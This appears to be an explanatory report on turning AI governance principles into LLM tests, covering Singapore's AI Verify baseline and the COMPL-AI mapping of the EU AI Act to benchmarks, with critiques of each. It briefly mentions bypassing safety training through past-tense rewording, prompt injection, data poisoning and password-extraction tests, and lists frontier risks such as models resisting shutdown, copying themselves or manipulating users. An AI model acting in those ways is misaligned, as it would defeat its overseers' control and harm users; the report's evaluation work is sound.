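# Which attributes of large language models to measure, and how governance principles map onto them

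## From principle to test: the background

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes a user's prompt and returns a likely continuation, such as an answer, a translation, a summary or code. Laws and ethics frameworks now set broad aims for these models, including fairness, robustness and sound handling of data. These aims, called governance principles, do not specify what to measure, and an evaluator can only give particular inputs to a particular model and examine the outputs.

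Evaluators connect governance principles to tests by choosing attributes, which are properties of a model's behaviour that a test can measure, such as its tendency to produce toxic text. Several bodies have proposed a baseline, a minimum set of attributes that developers should test in every model before release, whatever its use. Singapore's 2023 proposal has five: robustness, factuality, bias, toxicity generation and data governance.

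### What makes a language model hard to test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pre-training, developers feed billions or trillions of examples to a neural network, a web of simple processing units with adjustable connections called weights. An algorithm changes the weights whenever the network's output is wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result with selected examples and with rewards for outputs that people prefer. The model's ability to translate a sentence and its tendency to decline to insult someone both come from the weights, not from rules that somebody wrote.

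Ordinary software testing relies on test cases, which *Towards AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines as specifying the inputs, the procedure and the expected outcome. This is easy for a spam filter, because testers can collect emails that people have already labelled, run the filter on them and count its mistakes.

All three parts cause problems when the model is general-purpose. The input can be any text in any language, so no test set comes close to covering the possibilities, and small changes in wording can change the result. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training merely by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The procedure is not always repeatable, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. A request for advice or a short story also has no single expected outcome.

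The tester also does not know what the model will be used for. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) points out that one company typically trains the model and others then adapt it for anything from spell-checking to medical diagnosis, so its risks are hard to assess without a specific use in mind. The tester cannot rely on inspecting the model's mechanism instead. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability target, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give quantifiable assurances that a language model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

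### Where the principles come from

Two texts from the spring of 2019 stand behind many later lists. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group presented in April after more than 500 comments on its draft, contain seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
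- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Six weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its five principles cover many of the same topics: inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. In June 2019 the G20 based its own AI principles on the Recommendation. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* records that 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the text by the time of the 2024 revision. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment and has no legal force.

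National agencies and companies were also writing their own lists. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 such documents, 19 of them from private companies and 18 from government agencies. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34. No African or South American country had issued one. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Singapore's AI Verify, a framework for testing conventional AI systems, has eleven similar principles, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023) describes as consistent with American, European and OECD frameworks.

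The documents agree less than these counts suggest. Jobin and colleagues counted 68 documents under "justice and fairness" by grouping passages on discrimination, diversity, equal access to technology and the right to challenge a decision. A company could satisfy one of these principles while ignoring the others.

Some of the breadth is deliberate. The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and a text naming particular tests in 2019 would have been out of date by the time ChatGPT arrived in 2022. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the variety of people and interests involved also pushes any common text towards abstraction. Fairness, for example, is an "essentially contested concept" because people hold different and reasonable views of it, which lead to different requirements. Technical definitions of fairness include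 demographic parity, where each group receives favourable outcomes at the same rate, and counterfactual fairness, where a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Mökander and colleagues describe these two definitions as mutually exclusive, and measurement cannot determine which one to prefer.

Mittelstadt grants that vague wording, at best, leaves room to adapt a principle to local circumstances. More importantly for testing, he argues that agreement on a principle does not imply agreement on the norms and technical requirements derived from it. People make a value judgement when they translate a principle into a norm, and another when they translate the norm into a technical requirement, and each judgement needs its own justification. The fact that 47 jurisdictions endorse fairness therefore does not justify any particular fairness test.

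Under the OECD's robustness principle, systems should "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" risks, but an engineer cannot test for either until someone has decided what "appropriately" and "unreasonable" mean. The European expert group went further in July 2020, with an assessment list for its seven requirements. However, the list is a checklist that developers fill in about their own system, and it does not measure a model's behaviour.

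### The chain from principle to decision

Social scientists have met this problem before, since nobody can read democracy or ideology off a dial either. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level scheme from them. It starts with everything that people mean by a word, narrows this to one explicit definition with a link to things an observer can see, turns the definition into a measuring instrument, and ends with the measurements. Governance puts a principle above these four levels, and a threshold and a decision below them, which gives seven links:

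1. Principle: the broad aim in a law or framework.
2. Attribute: the property of the model's behaviour that evaluators choose to examine under that principle.
3. Construct: the exact concept that they want the test to measure.
4. Test: a definite set of inputs with a scoring rule. To operationalise an attribute is to turn it into such a test.
5. Score: the number that the test yields for one model.
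6. Threshold: the score that a model or application must reach to pass.
7. Decision: whether to release the model, restrict it, train it further or hold it back.

An evaluator who starts from the principle of fairness might choose bias in a text generator's output as the attribute to measure, which leaves out access and redress. Bias has many meanings, from political slant to worse performance in some dialects. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses stereotyping as its construct and tests for it with 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. The options are the girl, the boy and some version of "unknown", which is correct because the text gives no clue. This format leaves out free conversation, and the nine social categories come mostly from those that US employment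 regulators protect, so caste is not included. A bias score could record how far the answers lean towards the stereotype when the text leaves the matter open, or how much accuracy drops when the true answer goes against the stereotype (up to 3.4 percentage points in the models of 2021). Finally, someone has to choose a pass mark, which the questions cannot supply, and decide what happens to a model that misses it.

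Separating the third link from the fourth is useful because objections to each call for different expertise. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans a social group. Deciding what counts as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, is a conceptual question, which members of those groups or policymakers can debate as well as engineers can. Deciding whether linguists, crowdworkers or members of the groups should label the outputs is an operational question, and the choice can change the measured results. If evaluators don't write an explicit definition, it remains implicit in annotation guidelines and scoring code that few outsiders read. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept its makers say it measures, depends on how both questions are answered.

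### How evaluators test and score

The AI Verify Foundation distinguishes between testing approaches, which get outputs from a model, and scoring methods, which grade those outputs. It found three of each in its survey of the field.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same questions, so scores can be compared, and a run is easy to repeat. Benchmarks made up most of the evaluations the foundation catalogued. They suit closed questions much better than long conversations, and they cover only what their makers thought of. Once a benchmark is published, its questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then reproduce memorized answers.

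Red teaming means probing a model to bring out unwanted behaviour. In manual red teaming, people write the prompts and adapt them as they go. In automated red teaming, another model does this, for instance by trying variations of a prompt until one draws a toxic reply. Both methods can find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss. Manual red teaming is slow and expensive, and its quality depends on the skill and impartiality of the team. The AI Verify Foundation found no consistent practice in how organisations select and instruct red teamers. The number of failures found therefore depends on the effort put into the search as well as on the model. A single failure shows that a behaviour is possible, but finding none in two days of probing is only weak evidence that the model won't produce it.

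Scoring can be algorithmic, meaning that marks are calculated with a fixed formula. The formula may simply check whether the model picked the right option. For longer texts, measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare the wording of an output with a reference text and return a number between 0 and 1, so a good summary in different words will get a poor mark. Human scoring works better for open-ended answers, and the foundation regards it as the "gold standard" for judging whether outputs match what people prefer. However, human scorers are expensive, get tired, and drift towards the middle of a rating scale.

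The third method, model scoring, uses a model, often another language model, to score the answers. Evaluators call this model a judge. According to figures the foundation cites, model scoring is 22 times cheaper and 129 times faster than human scoring, but judges have their own biases, such as giving longer answers higher scores.

Evaluators can combine any approach with any scoring method. For example, the stereotyping questions by Parrish and colleagues are a benchmark with algorithmic scoring. The foundation recommends a benchmark with model scoring for toxicity. The model under test continues a set of sentence openings, and a separate classifier rates each continuation.

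### Capability and safety, model and application

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do and how well. Safety and trustworthiness evaluations measure how it tends to behave: whether it produces harmful or biased text, and whether it stays reliable when the input is unusual or hostile. The same topic can fall under both. For example, the AI Verify Foundation classifies recognising toxic text as a capability and producing it as a safety matter.

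The argument for a baseline rests on this distinction. Which capabilities matter depends on the use, which the organisation deploying the model knows best; a legal research tool and a children's tutor need different skills. The foundation holds that safety tests make sense for every model. The distinction is blurred, since the foundation classes factuality as a general capability but still includes it in the baseline. Some capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, are dangerous in themselves. The foundation puts these in a separate category of extreme risks and reserves the tests for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

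A model is also different from the product built on it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. An LLM application is any such product, with its own instructions, data sources and filters. A filter may catch toxic text that the model alone would have shown to the user. Adapting a model can also make it less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

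Mökander and colleagues propose audits at three levels: the company that develops the model, the model before its release, and each application. They reject the choice between testing applications and testing models as a false one. Developers can best deal with problems in the sourcing of training data, for example, and a fault they miss can reappear in every product that uses the model.

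## How Singapore reduced eleven principles to five attributes

The five attributes in Singapore's baseline come from the third part of *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, which the AI Verify Foundation released in October 2023 as a draft for discussion. The foundation started with the eleven principles of AI Verify and set aside four that it did not consider relevant to developing and testing a model. It then asked two questions about each of the other seven, which narrowed them to three, and turned those three into five attributes.

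### The eleven AI Verify principles

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) launched AI Verify in May 2022 for conventional systems, such as a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) has a short definition of each principle:

- **Transparency:** people affected by a system receive appropriate information about it.
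- **Explainability:** the owner can assess which factors led to a decision.
- **Repeatability and reproducibility:** the system performs consistently, and an independent party can get the same results from similar inputs.
- **Safety:** the system does not harm humans, particularly physically.
- **Security:** the system, its data and its infrastructure have protection from unauthorised access, disclosure, modification, destruction or disruption.
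- **Robustness:** the system withstands attacks and manipulation, and still functions when the input is unexpected.
- **Fairness:** the system does not discriminate against individuals or groups in unintended and inappropriate ways.
- **Data governance:** the organisation follows good practice on data quality, compliance and lineage (where the data came from and how it changed).
- **Accountability:** particular people and structures answer for the system's proper functioning.
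- **Human agency and oversight:** humans can oversee and control the system at the appropriate points.
- **Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being:** the system benefits people and the planet.

The number of principles varies by source. PDPC's early plan, *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), has twelve in four areas, and the OECD's page on AI Verify gives eight.

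AI Verify combines technical tests, which run on the model itself, with process checks, for which a company supplies documentary evidence. Only explainability, robustness and fairness have technical tests. The sample report applies the framework to a mock credit model. In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the toolkit perturbed the input data. The fairness test compared error rates for two genders. The report covers 85 process checks across all eleven principles. The company had evidence for 32, had not implemented 29 and marked 24 as not applicable.

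According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the toolkit could not test generative AI, such as language models, and it set no pass or fail marks for the systems it could test. The foundation still considered the principles "instructive" for choosing language model tests because they matched international practice.

### The taxonomy behind the baseline

Before it recommended anything, the AI Verify Foundation surveyed the tests that already existed and sorted them into five categories:

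- **General capabilities,** such as reasoning, summarising, using tools, working in several languages, and knowledge and factuality.
- **Domain-specific capabilities,** in law, medicine and finance.
- **Safety and trustworthiness,** which has six headings: toxicity generation, bias, machine ethics, psychological traits, robustness and data governance.
- **Extreme risks,** such as skill at cyberattacks or a tendency to resist being shut down.
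- **Undesirable use cases,** such as disinformation, adult content and information on illegal activity.

The baseline draws mostly on the safety and trustworthiness category. The foundation left the testing of capabilities to the deploying organisation, which knows the intended use, and the testing of extreme risks to the developers of frontier models. It found no existing tests for several of the extreme risks, including deception.

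It is less clear why undesirable use cases are outside the baseline, since the foundation gives no argument for leaving them out. It recorded tests for them only when it came across them, without searching systematically. Because the baseline excludes these use cases, a model that politely explained how to commit a crime could do well on all five attributes.

### From eleven principles to seven

In June 2023 IMDA and the company Aicadium had published a discussion paper on trust in generative AI. It covered six topics: accountability, the use of data in training, model development and deployment, independent evaluation, safety research, and AI for the public good. Since the catalogue deals with model development, deployment and testing, the foundation kept the seven principles it judged relevant to that topic:

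- explainability
- reproducibility
- robustness
- fairness
- data governance
- human agency and oversight
- security

This left out transparency, safety, accountability, and inclusive growth and well-being. The foundation does not give a separate reason for each. Accountability and inclusive growth were probably omitted because the discussion paper treated accountability and the public good as separate topics. The omission of safety is more surprising, since the baseline is meant to "ensure a minimum level of LLM safety". Safety was probably dropped because AI Verify used the word narrowly. Its safety principle stressed physical harm, and its process checks covered risk assessments and backup systems. But without that principle, false or abusive text had no obvious place among the remaining seven.

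### Two questions for each principle

The foundation asked whether each of the seven principles relates to model evaluation and applies to language models in general, regardless of their use. It excluded four principles on these grounds.

**Human agency and oversight.** The foundation excluded this principle as unrelated to model evaluation. It concerns organisational structures, decision-making and control measures, and prompting a model cannot show whether a bank has someone review its loan refusals. The AI Verify checks in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) fit this reading. They cover whether the people overseeing a system have adequate training and can get the information they need to investigate past decisions.

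**Security.** The AI Verify Foundation writes that security does not "conventionally" relate to model evaluation because it is mainly about an organisation's own protective measures. Elsewhere in the catalogue, however, the foundation calls for future work on testing the security of applications against two attacks: prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that an application will read, and dataset poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data.

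**Reproducibility** does relate to model evaluation, since a tester can enter the same prompt twice and compare the outputs. The foundation excluded it because it is not always desirable. Language models are stochastic, meaning that chance affects their output, and the foundation argues that strict reproducibility could be counterproductive in creative writing. Someone who asks twice for the opening line of a story probably wants two different lines.

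The foundation accepts that explainability also relates to model evaluation, but objects that most language models are black boxes, so it is inherently difficult to tell why they produced a particular output. It suggests that explainability may be more relevant to specific applications, such as one that can cite what it finds in an external database. It may reconsider if research makes the models easier to interpret.

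Robustness and fairness passed with little discussion. Data governance also passed, although the foundation never directly answers either question for it. Its only analysis is one sentence extending the principle to cover a model's tendency to memorise and repeat training data.

### How three principles became five attributes

The table shows what the foundation derived from each surviving principle and which tests it recommended.

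| Principle | What the foundation takes it to cover in a language model | Attribute | Recommended test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Accurate and reliable output when the input is hostile or unfamiliar | Robustness | DecodingTrust |
| Robustness | Accurate output without "hallucination", the invention of false information | Factuality | TruthfulQA |
| Fairness | Output that is not biased | Bias | BBQ, UCI Adult, GlobalOpinionQA, TwitterAAE |
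| Fairness | The tendency to generate toxic statements | Toxicity generation | RealToxicityPrompts, scored by Perspective API |
| Data governance | The tendency to repeat training data in outputs | Data governance | Enron Email Dataset for personal data; a HELM dataset for other data |

For several attributes the foundation also names a larger test suite that evaluators can use to run the benchmarks, such as HELM or BIG-bench.

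Bias has four benchmarks because the foundation recommends testing four kinds of it: stereotyping, unfair predictions about people, uneven representation of opinions from around the world, and worse performance for some varieties of English. Its taxonomy has seven kinds, and the foundation does not say why the baseline has no test for the other three: political slant, how often a model mentions different groups, and whether it is more offensive about some groups than others.

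The foundation does explain that it chose tests for their comprehensiveness, ease of implementation and scalability. It also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used TruthfulQA on their own models, which shows that the benchmark was popular and practical but not that it was a good measure of factuality. For the data governance tests, a tester needs to know what was in the training data to check whether a model is repeating it, and developers rarely disclose this. The foundation therefore accepts earlier researchers' assumption that the data probably included the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt company's correspondence.

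### What matters, or what evaluators can test?

Choosing principles that relate to model evaluation is close to choosing those that can be tested, which is reasonable for a catalogue of tests. The resulting list therefore doesn't rank principles by importance. Human oversight, for example, may well matter more than toxicity in a system that refuses loans, and its absence from the baseline means only that an organisation has to check it some other way.

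The treatment of explainability supports the same conclusion. By the foundation's own account, explainability relates to model evaluation and was dropped mainly because it was hard to measure. The remark about applications is also largely about feasibility, since an application with a database can cite sources and a model on its own usually cannot.

Data governance passed much more easily, although AI Verify treats it as a matter of organisational practice, like security and human oversight. The data governance checks in the Future of Privacy Forum's crosswalk cover data quality, lineage, regulatory compliance and the team's competence, and AI Verify had no technical test for any of these. On a strict reading, all three principles should have failed the question about model evaluation. But the foundation extended data governance to cover memorisation, for which researchers had already built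 tests, and did not extend security to cover prompt injection, which it listed as an area for future tests.

The resulting attribute is only loosely connected to the principle. A developer could train a model on unlawfully collected data and still score well if the model never reproduces any of it. A model could also score badly because it reproduces whole pages, even if its developer documented and licensed every source.

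The foundation's analysis relies mostly on the idea that a principle "may be extended to encompass" something else. It extends fairness in this way to include toxicity. The foundation's definition of toxicity includes hate speech, which fits under fairness well enough, but also violent and profane language, which a model could use equally with every user without discriminating against anybody.

Factuality falls under robustness, where it fits less well. In AI Verify's technical test, a model is robust if its accuracy is similar on the original and the perturbed data. A model that got 30% of its answers right both times would therefore count as perfectly robust, even though most of its answers were wrong. The foundation's table describes robustness more broadly, as confidence that a system will perform "according to intended purpose, even when encountering unexpected inputs". If giving true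 answers is part of the purpose, factuality belongs there. But by the same reasoning, so would translation and arithmetic, which the foundation left to deployers because they depend on how the model is used.

The argument against reproducibility also weakens the case for factuality, because creative writing does not need to be true any more than it needs to be repeatable. The best reply is probably that people ask general-purpose models factual questions whatever the product was built for, and a false answer can mislead them, whereas a differently worded answer usually does no harm. That is a good reason to test factuality in every model, but it is an argument from harm, so it belongs under the safety principle that the foundation had already dropped.

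The foundation later moved in this direction itself. In May 2025 it revised AI Verify to cover generative AI, keeping the same eleven principles. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework for Traditional and Generative AI* puts tests for hallucination and general toxicity under safety. Tests for toxic output against individuals or groups remain under fairness, tests with perturbed prompts under robustness, and measures against reproducing training data under data governance. Safety has also grown, and the online version, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, has 17 checks for it, more than for any other principle. The revision hardly changed the attributes, but it did change what falls under the principles they were supposed to derive from.

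This suggests that the attributes came largely from the research literature and that the foundation matched them to principles afterwards. Four of the five share their names with headings in the taxonomy's safety category, which the foundation adapted largely from DecodingTrust, a 2023 test suite. The principles may still have had some influence. Machine ethics and psychological traits were headings in the same category and had published tests, but the baseline includes neither. The foundation does not explain why it left them out, but they are not obviously part of robustness, fairness or data governance.

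Stretching the principles in this way is defensible. AI Verify wrote them for systems that classify and predict. A credit model, for example, does not generate text, so nobody had needed a principle about offensive or made-up text. Extending the old principles instead of writing new ones kept the link to frameworks that other governments recognised. The foundation also claimed only to "take reference from" the principles, which is weaker than claiming to derive the attributes from them. All five attributes are sensible to test, but their mapping to the principles is the weak point. A good toxicity score, for example, should not count as evidence of fairness in general without further argument.

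### The foundation's own caveats

The AI Verify Foundation anticipated part of this criticism. It states that it does not endorse "the reliability and validity" of the tests it recommends, and that the field lacks widely accepted standards for judging them. It describes the list as "a starting point, rather than a comprehensive and fully matured solution" and expects to revise it as better tests appear.

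The disclaimer about validity covers only the tests, though. Replacing them all with better ones would still leave factuality classified under robustness. The description of the list as a starting point also covers the choice of attributes, but it fits poorly with other passages, where the foundation calls the baseline its "policy position" and considers the tests a necessary step in ensuring that a model meets a minimum safety threshold. The foundation does not say what score would meet that threshold.

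The draft catalogue had a practical use from the beginning. Clyde & Co's *Singapore* (2023), a law firm briefing, reports that IMDA and the foundation launched a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox on 31 October 2023, with the catalogue as a shared resource for participating companies. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* still lists the catalogue as a draft, alongside IMDA's newer Starter Kit for testing applications.

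### Advice on using the baseline

The AI Verify Foundation recommends choosing tests that suit the people who will use the model. Bias is its main example, because what counts as bias depends on users' demographics and their social and cultural setting. Its survey had found that most benchmarks were in English and that toxicity and bias were usually framed from a Western perspective, although a statement that is harmless in one country may be offensive in another. Where no suitable test exists, the foundation says organisations should run generic tests as a "minimum precautionary measure".

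Adapting tests to local context is sensible, but it weakens the idea of a universal baseline. Developers in Jakarta and Toronto who each test for bias with local questions have both followed the advice, but their scores are not comparable. Using BBQ would make the scores comparable, but they would mostly reflect American social categories. Only the list of attributes stays universal, and each organisation has to decide how far to adapt the tests.

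The foundation also advises organisations to consider rerunning the tests after fine-tuning. Once a company has trained the model on its own medical or legal records, the original developer's scores may no longer be accurate.

Adding tools to a model calls for more selective retesting. The foundation's example is an application that draws on a trusted store of documents to improve its answers. For this case, the foundation recommends more specific robustness and bias tests to see how the model performs with those documents, and periodic retests after deployment, especially if the tools keep changing. It thinks the data governance tests may not need repeating, because the documents do not affect the training data.

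That last piece of advice is risky because it follows from the baseline's narrower version of data governance, which mentions only the repetition of training data. In the foundation's taxonomy, data governance also covers whether a model leaks sensitive information that it receives during use. A company that connects a model to its personnel files creates a new way for private information to get out, even though the training data hasn't changed.

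The five attributes are a baseline, and the most capable models need further testing. The foundation asks every developer to check whether its model might pose frontier risks, such as enabling larger cyberattacks, copying itself without human help or manipulating its users. If so, the developer should also test for those risks with the latest available methods.

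## How the EU AI Act's principles were turned into benchmarks

A year after Singapore's catalogue, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI attempted something similar with the EU's AI Act, a law published in July 2024. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) restates the Act's provisions as technical requirements for language models, which the researchers matched to benchmarks where they could. Their reading is unofficial, and they warn against treating the results as a legal assessment.

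### From legal duties to technical requirements

The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those in education or critical infrastructure, and for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", have extra duties. Guldimann and colleagues collected the duties for all these categories, because a company that builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model has to meet both sets. They tagged each requirement with its category so that developers can skip those that don't apply.

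The researchers then restated each duty as a property that people already try to measure in language models. For example, a duty to withstand manipulation by outsiders became resistance to prompt injection. Finally, they grouped the requirements under principles from Recital 27, an introductory passage that helps explain the Act. The recital takes seven principles from the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines but does not define accountability, so COMPL-AI uses the other six.

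The principles are therefore mostly headings, and the requirements come from the more specific text below them. That text still leaves much unspecified, and it is mostly about whole systems, while the researchers could test only the model.

### From Article 15 to a score

The requirement for robustness shows how the method works:

1. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 55 requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk.
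2. The researchers restate these duties as "robustness and predictability" and file the requirement under technical robustness and safety.
3. They choose five benchmarks. For one of them, they draw 500 random questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects such as medicine and history. They alter the questions in ten ways that should not affect the answer, including typos, filler words, synonyms and changes of dialect.
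4. The score is the model's accuracy on the altered questions divided by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. A model that drops from 80% to 76% scores 0.95.
5. They average this score with those from the other four benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 for altered wording and 0.90 for the whole requirement. Averaging that with its 0.77 for resistance to cyberattacks gives 0.83 for the principle.

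Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but nobody can tell from a score of 0.83 whether a model is robust enough to mark school exams. Guldimann and colleagues accept that they cannot draw conclusions about compliance until official standards exist. Article 15 also allows developers to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", such as a backup system. A product could therefore comply even if its model is fragile, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

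The altered questions hardly separated the models, which all scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 0.98 although it got only 59% on the ordinary MMLU exam. The differences came mainly from two contrast sets, which contain texts or questions edited so that the correct answer changes. Mistral-7B scored 0.12 on film reviews with their sentiment reversed, probably because it repeated the answer for the original review. The average thus combines how well a model ignores irrelevant changes and how well it notices changes that affect the answer.

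The remaining two benchmarks test consistency. In one, the model forecasts quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by five future dates. The other checks the model's descriptions of a topic for contradictions.

### The full mapping

| Principle | Technical requirement | Provisions cited | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None for the model itself | Recital 27 | None |
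| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability | Articles 15, 55 | Altered MMLU questions, BoolQ and IMDB contrast sets, forecast and self-consistency checks |
| | Cyberattack resilience | Articles 15, 55 | TensorTrust, LLM RuLES |
| | Corrigibility | Article 7 | **No usable test** |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data suitability | Article 10, Annex XI | Toxicity and bias of the training data |
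| | No copyright infringement | Article 53 | Memorisation of copyrighted books |
| | User privacy protection | Article 2 | Memorisation of personal data |
| Transparency | Capabilities, performance and limitations | Articles 13, 51, 53 | MMLU, AI2 Reasoning Challenge, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, HumanEval |
| | Interpretability | Articles 13, 14 | Calibration on TriviaQA and BIG-Bench |
| | Disclosure of AI presence | Article 50 | 74 questions about whether the model is human |
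| | Traceability | Article 50 | Detection of a watermark |
| | Explainability | Article 13 | **No usable test** |
| | Summary of risks | Articles 9, 27 | Summary of other results |
| | Summary of evaluations | Articles 53, 55, Annex XI | Summary of other results |
| | General description | Articles 11, 53, Annexes IV, XI | Form for the developer |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias | Articles 10, 15, Annex XI, recitals | RedditBias, BBQ, BOLD |
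| | Absence of discrimination | Article 10, Annex IV, Recital 110 | DecodingTrust income test, FaiRLLM |
| Social and environmental well-being | Environmental impact | Articles 40, 95, Annex XI | Form, with an estimate of energy use and emissions |
| | Harmful content and toxicity | Recitals 75, 110 | RealToxicityPrompts, AdvBench |

Twelve of the 18 requirements have benchmarks, four rely on forms or summaries, and the other two, corrigibility and explainability, have neither. Corrigibility means how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome. The researchers found no agreed technical definition of it, and corrigibility depends heavily on the rest of the system. For explainability, a tester can ask the model to explain its answer, but such explanations are often unreliable. The principle of human agency and oversight produced no requirement for the model because it concerns how people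 deploy and control a system, which is also why Singapore left it out.

The legal basis is much stronger for some rows than for others. Article 7 lists factors for deciding which uses count as high-risk, so it creates no duty to make a model corrigible. The researchers argue that a system whose outcomes are hard to reverse is more likely to be classified as high-risk. The toxicity row rests only on two recitals, which help courts interpret the law but do not impose duties.

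In other rows, the test measures something different from what the duty requires. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law, whereas the benchmark tests whether the model can continue passages from copyrighted books. The mismatch is larger for capabilities. Developers have to document their evaluation results, but COMPL-AI gives a model a higher transparency score for doing better on tests of abilities such as coding. A developer who openly published poor results would meet the duty but still get a low transparency score.

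### The results for 12 models

Guldimann and colleagues ran the suite on nine open and three closed models. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 for Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. All the models are now well behind the frontier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

| Principle | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.40 (Mistral-7B) | 0.83 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
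| Privacy and data governance | 0.99 (several models) | 1.00 (several models) |
| Transparency | 0.46 (Yi-34B) | 0.71 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.58 (Llama 2-7B) | 0.68 (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Yi-34B) |
| Social and environmental well-being | 0.96 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Yi-34B) | 0.99 (Claude 3 Opus) |

The near-perfect privacy scores are the least informative. Without access to the training data, the researchers had to guess which books and email addresses a model might have memorised, and they concede that this made the tests largely ineffective. The well-being scores cover only toxicity and leave out the environment. One of the two toxicity benchmarks gives the model harmful instructions, such as a request for steps to steal someone's identity, and rates how toxic the reply sounds, so a calm, detailed guide to identity theft could pass.

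The overall score is a simple average of the scores on the five principles, because the Act does not rank its requirements. As a result, privacy and well-being together added at least 0.39 to every model's overall score, even though models barely differed on these two principles.

The low fairness scores also need careful interpretation. In one test, the model recommends 20 films by a director, first to a neutral user and then to one with a stated age, religion or other characteristic, and the score depends on how much the lists overlap. No model scored above 0.41 on this test, but recommending different films to a teenager and a pensioner is not obviously discrimination. In the other test, the model predicts people's incomes, and the score measures how much the predictions differ between the sexes, without considering accuracy. A model that put everybody in the same income bracket would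 therefore get a perfect score. Mistral-7B scored 1.00 on incomes and 0.02 on films, so its average of 0.51 doesn't reflect its performance on either test.

When asked whether they were human, sometimes in misleading ways, Yi-34B answered correctly only 36% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 59%. Scores for resilience to cyberattacks, including attempts to trick the model into revealing a password, ranged from 0.27 for Mistral-7B to 0.80 for Claude 3 Opus. Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.71 on capabilities, more than most of the open models, but had the worst scores for interpretability and discrimination. Every model scored zero for traceability because none came with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text.

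The researchers concluded that none of the models complied with the Act, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about their training and data, which could be established without a benchmark. In its launch statement, INSAIT suggested that the regulation needed refining because copyright and privacy are difficult to test. Access to training data would probably help at least as much as refining the regulation.

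### The second version of COMPL-AI

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt *COMPL-AI* on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. As of March 2026, its code repository listed 27 benchmarks. The additions include harder tests of mathematics, science and programming, because older ones no longer challenged the best models or had leaked into training data. Three benchmarks of honesty and factual accuracy are grouped under a new heading, "societal alignment".

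Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on benchmarks with the same name. The original suite often scored multiple-choice questions by the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, while the new one scores the model's written answer.

The new list has no benchmarks for copyright, privacy, training data or watermarks, but the update is unfinished and the developers may restore them. The suite currently has nine capability benchmarks and none for the principle of privacy and data governance. Support for the EU's Code of Practice is still a goal.

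### What the Code of Practice requires of evaluations

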